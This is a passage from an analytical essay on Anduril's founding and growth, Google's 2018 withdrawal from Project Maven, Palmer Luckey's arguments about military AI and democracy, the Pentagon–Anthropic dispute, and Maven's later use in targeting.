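The announcement doesn't support the idea that Anduril helped create the Maven Smart System. The companies presented the system as a Palantir product and Lattice as a separate, "complementary" one that they were now connecting to it. They did not mention any earlier Anduril work on Maven, including any contribution its 2018 and 2019 research may have made to the display, although past experience with the programme would have helped to sell the partnership.

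Anduril and Palantir also work together on TITAN, an Army ground station that gathers intelligence data for targeting. The Army gave them a combined $192 million in TITAN orders in 2026 and expects eight stations over 18 months, according to Lawrence (2026) in *Army’s TITAN platform moving into production phase with $192M delivery award*.

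## Anduril's case for military AI work, and the replies

In a Washington Post column on 8 August 2018, two of Anduril's founders, Luckey and Stephens, criticised Google for leaving Project Maven. The column appeared two months after Google announced its withdrawal and seven months before The Intercept reported Anduril's Maven contract. Luckey and Stephens wrote that they understood and shared tech workers' desire to build things that help people. But they argued that "ostracizing the U.S. military" could have the opposite of the effect the protesters intended, and that companies that wanted peace should "stand with, not against," the country's defence community. Luckey was blunter when he announced the column on his website, writing that getting "smart on national security" would often "mean picking sides".

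Fang objected that Luckey and Stephens had not mentioned Anduril's own Maven work, which by his account was just beginning as the column went to print. Readers would have wanted to know that the writers were joining the programme they were criticising Google for leaving, though the omission doesn't make their argument wrong. A publicity clause like the one in Google's Maven agreement might have kept them from mentioning the work, but they didn't have to write about Maven. The objection depends on Fang's timing, and he gave only a year, 2018, for the start of the work. Anduril did not respond to his request for comment.

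### Luckey's arguments about rivals

At the Web Summit in Lisbon that November, someone asked Luckey about a "digital Geneva Convention", an international rulebook for AI weapons. He said it would not solve the problem. He had no hope that it would stop China from using surveillance tools to watch all its citizens, and little confidence that it would stop Russia from building weapons that find and fire on targets without human involvement. He said that "technological superiority is a prerequisite for ethical superiority" and argued that the United States had to stay ahead of these countries because they were a bigger threat than Western democracies abusing the technology.

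His doubts about treaties have held up well. Kraus notes that after more than a decade of effort at the United Nations, governments have not even agreed on a definition of autonomy. But a government can limit its own weapons without a treaty, and a company can limit what it sells. Luckey's remark about superiority isn't an argument against such limits either, because a country with the best technology still has to decide how to use it.

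The Intercept also wrote that Luckey thought people should trust the United States to use AI "without any ethical constraints", but that phrase is Fang's. On this point, he quotes Luckey only as saying that the country "has a really strong record of protecting human rights". Someone can believe that and reject a treaty but still accept limits from American law, as Luckey did in 2026.

Fang complained in 2019 that Luckey had not directly answered the main worries about AI weapons, including that hackers could seize them or that they could start a war by accident. Luckey gave a fuller answer in an interview with Peter Robinson that the Hoover Institution (2026) recorded in May. Robinson read him a warning from Henry Kissinger that nobody can tell what will happen when opposing AI fighter planes meet. Luckey replied that Kissinger was probably thinking of large language models, the kind of AI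 behind ChatGPT, which can behave unpredictably. He said engineers can build the software that flies a fighter to respond the same way every time. He also dismissed the fear that such software might mistake a fishing boat for a Chinese destroyer, saying that a destroyer's heat, outline, radio emissions and wake are so distinctive that he would bet his life on the detection.

This argument answers only part of the worry. Software that responds consistently can also repeat its mistakes, and a destroyer is unusually easy to recognise. Manson told Hendrix that even at sea, spray on a camera lens could make Maven's algorithms lose track of a ship. On land, the software has to deal with people, and a mistake can kill civilians. The military is also already using language models in targeting, so Luckey can't leave them out of his argument.

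### His argument about democracy

In 2026 Luckey argued less about rivals and more about who should control the technology, in response to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. Anthropic wanted its contract to forbid using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk" and banning government use of its services. A federal judge overturned that decision in August, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

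*Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong* (Angelo, 2026) quotes Luckey's New York Post interview about the dispute. Luckey said that such decisions should stay "in the hands of the people", meaning the officials they elect. He argued that if a defence company goes beyond the law in choosing its customers, the result is a "corporatocracy" in which executives have "de facto control over U.S. foreign policy". According to Angelo, Luckey cited Google's exit from Maven as an earlier case and warned of a world where executives had "more foreign policy power than the president".

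### Did Google's refusal change what the Pentagon built?

Google's refusal changed who worked on Maven more than what they built. Another company kept Google's algorithms running after March 2019, and Palantir built the display. One member of the Maven team told Manson that the programme "brought Palantir back to life". The protest by Google's employees ended up helping Palantir, which they had named as the sort of company they didn't want Google to resemble.

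Some of Maven's staff believe Google's refusal also led to deaths. In a LinkedIn post that Kraus quotes, one team member blamed Google's resistance for the ten civilian deaths in a 2021 drone strike in Kabul. Maven played no part in the strike, and he argued that the civilians would have lived if it had been applied to drone video sooner.

He is right only if the protest set Maven back considerably, better software would otherwise have been running on that drone's video, that software would have detected what the analysts missed, and the people ordering the strike would have believed it. The first condition is doubtful. Google left Maven more than two years before the strike, and work on its algorithms ended because Apple bought the firm maintaining them, not because of the protest. Google's engineers might have improved the software faster than their successors did, but Manson told Hendrix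 that it was "extremely shonky" for years after its first success in Somalia.

Another important member of the team had seen American forces attack their own side in 2011. He told Manson that an algorithm would never have taken that shot, and that "the machine can't be worse than a human". Manson gives a counterexample from Afghanistan in 2001, when the battery ran out in a device American troops were using to call in a strike. When the device came back on, it had replaced the enemy's coordinates with its own, and the missile hit the Americans. Kraus thinks AI can save lives by spotting civilians quickly. He adds that commanders who can find targets more efficiently may order more strikes, so the overall effect on civilian deaths is unclear.

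Luckey told Robinson that one of his reasons for founding Anduril was a "national divorce" he had seen in the early 2010s between the tech industry and the country's security agencies. Poulson (2020), in *Reports of a Silicon Valley/Military Divide Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, tested the idea of such a rift against four and a half years of public contract data. Dollar totals can mislead because a contract may commit the government to nothing and still allow it to spend billions. The Pentagon's cloud contract with Microsoft, for example, began with $0 committed and a maximum of $10 billion. Poulson therefore ranked each agency's suppliers by committed, current and maximum value, and kept each company's best rank.

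Of the well-known tech companies Poulson studied, only Facebook, Apple and Twitter seemed to be staying out of major military and law enforcement contracts. Even Google had kept its defence ties. Its former chief executive, Eric Schmidt, chaired two bodies advising the government on defence technology and AI, and in 2020 Google Cloud won a secure cloud contract through the Defense Innovation Unit. Poulson concluded that Google had settled on supporting the Pentagon's cloud computing and cybersecurity while avoiding direct work on weapons.

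Poulson sympathised with the protesters, and he acknowledges that the database he used is full of errors. His figures also start in about 2016, so they can't rule out the earlier rift that Luckey described. They are still good evidence that Google's decision did not cut the military off from the industry. This weakens Luckey and Stephens's warning about ostracism, but it also means the protesters were unlikely to stop Maven through one company's refusal, because so many other suppliers were willing.

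### Were the protesters right about targeting?

On targeting, the evidence since 2018 mostly supports the protesters. Robert Work, who set up Maven, told Manson that for him AI was always about pursuing two kinds of autonomy. "Autonomy at rest" meant software that identifies targets and matches them with weapons, which is roughly what the Maven Smart System became. "Autonomy on the move" meant robots and drones that would cross the front lines before any soldier did. Early on, the team hoped to include missiles as well as drones, and Manson told Hendrix that the campaigners' worries on these points were "well-founded". Work may be describing his old plans more neatly in hindsight, but the military has since used Maven much as he described.

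After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to find possible targets and passed their locations to the Ukrainians. The Americans called them "points of interest" to avoid implying that they had joined the war. The corps shared 70 of them on some days and 267 on its busiest day.

In 2026 the United States used Maven in its war against Iran. Manson told Hendrix that by early April the military's Central Command had reported hitting more than 12,000 targets, including 1,000 in the first 24 hours. The command said it was using a variety of AI tools, and that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to as little as seconds. It did not name Maven, but Manson reported that it was using the Maven Smart System, which ran both computer vision and Claude. She cautioned that AI was not necessarily the reason for the number of strikes.

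People still make the final decision to strike, but they do less of the work that leads up to it. The system's developers, whom Manson watched in 2023 and 2024, counted six points where a human took part in a decision. Software was replacing people at three of them, and the human's role was becoming that of a supervisor at one. One officer described agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." General Chris Donahue, who led the corps during its early support for Ukraine, later agreed that Maven was a weapons system, although Google had told the public in 2018 that its technology was for "non-offensive uses only".

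The letter's main argument, that a supplier can't control what its customer does with the software, also looks stronger now. The Intercept reports that an American strike on the first day of the war killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. When Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the military had used his company's tools in the strike, he said he did not know.

None of this embarrasses Anduril as it does Google. Luckey was already talking in 2018 about soldiers designating targets for machines. In an interview for *Inside Anduril* (Garfinkle, 2026), Schimpf accepted that people have used the company's products to kill and will do so again, though he added, "I don't ever celebrate it." The founders think helping the American military find targets is proper work for engineers, and they can point to Ukraine's defence as an example. The protesters correctly predicted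 how the Pentagon would use Maven, but that doesn't settle whether the use is wrong.

### Who should decide?

Luckey's argument about democracy starts from a real practical problem. In Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026), he said that if every supplier set its own conditions, the Pentagon would face a "patchwork" of rules and have to check each operation against several companies' terms. He has also argued that even a term as harmless as "you cannot target innocent civilians" requires someone to judge who counts as a civilian, and that a supplier should have no say in that judgment.

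Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who has long called for more government oversight of AI, accepts that the Pentagon might reasonably drop a supplier for this reason and hire an easier one. But he thinks Luckey uses "believe in democracy" to mean both that elected leaders control the military and that a private company must do whatever work the government wants or face crushing retaliation. Few people in this debate would dispute the first idea, but Wiblin considers the second closer to how China or North Korea operates. He also cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which nearly twice as many Americans supported companies restricting military use of their AI as said the military should use it however it wants. That result is awkward for someone who wants the matter left to the people, although democracies don't make policy by poll.

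Wiblin is right about the two meanings, and Google's exit from Maven is a poor example of what Luckey fears. Google finished its contract and didn't block any military operation, and the Pentagon continued with other suppliers. An executive gains power over policy only if the government can't readily switch suppliers. The Anthropic dispute came closer to meeting that condition, since the Pentagon allowed six months to phase out the company's tools and offered extensions to commanders who needed longer.

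Luckey also weakened his own case when he told Axios that somebody with more tact could probably have got "something equivalent to those policies" from the Pentagon. If that is true, a company can set limits without endangering democracy. He told Robinson that Anduril uses its own money "to decide what products to build", so it can hardly object when Google decides not to build something.

Michael Brown, who directed the Defense Innovation Unit, made a similar argument in 2019, saying that the place to express concern about weapons was "at the ballot box" and that workplaces should not be democracies. His point about workplaces is fair, but voters can judge only what they know about. The public learned of Google's Maven work from the press, and the Pentagon then refused to release any of its records on that work.

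Google has since moved close to Luckey's position. It dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, and its 2026 agreement on classified networks lets the military use Gemini for "any lawful purpose". Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal when news of it leaked, and that the total later reached about 1,000. More than 4,000 had signed the 2018 letter. This time, managers told staff that Google "proudly" works with the military.

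Under the agreement, the technology "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, said Google has to remove the models' safeguards if they block something lawful that the government wants to do. Alex Turner, a scientist at Google DeepMind who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, called it "shameful".

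A former employee who had resigned over Maven said staff now have less influence, partly because layoffs have made tech workers easier to replace and partly because Google, after 2018, closed many of the internal mailing lists and the social network that staff had used to organise. Google's managers can also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have accepted similar terms. The backlash, rather than the letter's arguments, seems to have decided the matter in 2018, so it is not surprising that the managers returned to military work once the pressure eased.

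### Anduril's growth

Anduril was still small two years after Google's announcement. Poulson's 2020 study described it and Palantir as "modest players" in defence contracting beside companies such as IBM, Microsoft, Dell and Amazon. Even the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory ranked substantially higher. Anduril has since grown very quickly. Washington Technology's *Anduril hauls in $5B for Series H round* (2026) reports that revenue doubled to $2.2 billion in 2025, and the company projects $4.3 billion for 2026. Investors valued it at $30.5 billion in June 2025 and $61 billion in May 2026. By October, an offer to buy employees' shares valued it at $90 billion, according to Dina's *Anduril tender values the company at $90bn, up from $61bn in May* (2026).

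The timing of Anduril's growth doesn't fit the explanation that it came from taking work Google refused. If it had, the contract data should have shown some sign of it by 2020. Those data omit classified work and much subcontracting, so they could have missed a Maven contract, but they are unlikely to have missed the start of a business this large.

Anduril also built its business on products that Google had not been supplying. Garfinkle traces the company's first sale to its border surveillance towers, which it demonstrated to the Department of Homeland Security in September 2017, months before Google's employees protested. Its later business came from defences against drones, an autonomous submarine for Australia, an unmanned fighter for the Air Force and, in March 2026, an Army deal worth up to $20 billion over ten years. Garfinkle describes Russia's invasion of Ukraine as a turning point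 for the industry, after which Anduril went from one of the most controversial companies in tech to a regular supplier of weapons.

Google's exit may have helped Anduril indirectly. The company has boasted of hiring engineers from Google, and the protests gave Luckey and Stephens a chance to present Anduril as the company that would work with the military. Nobody has measured how much either helped.
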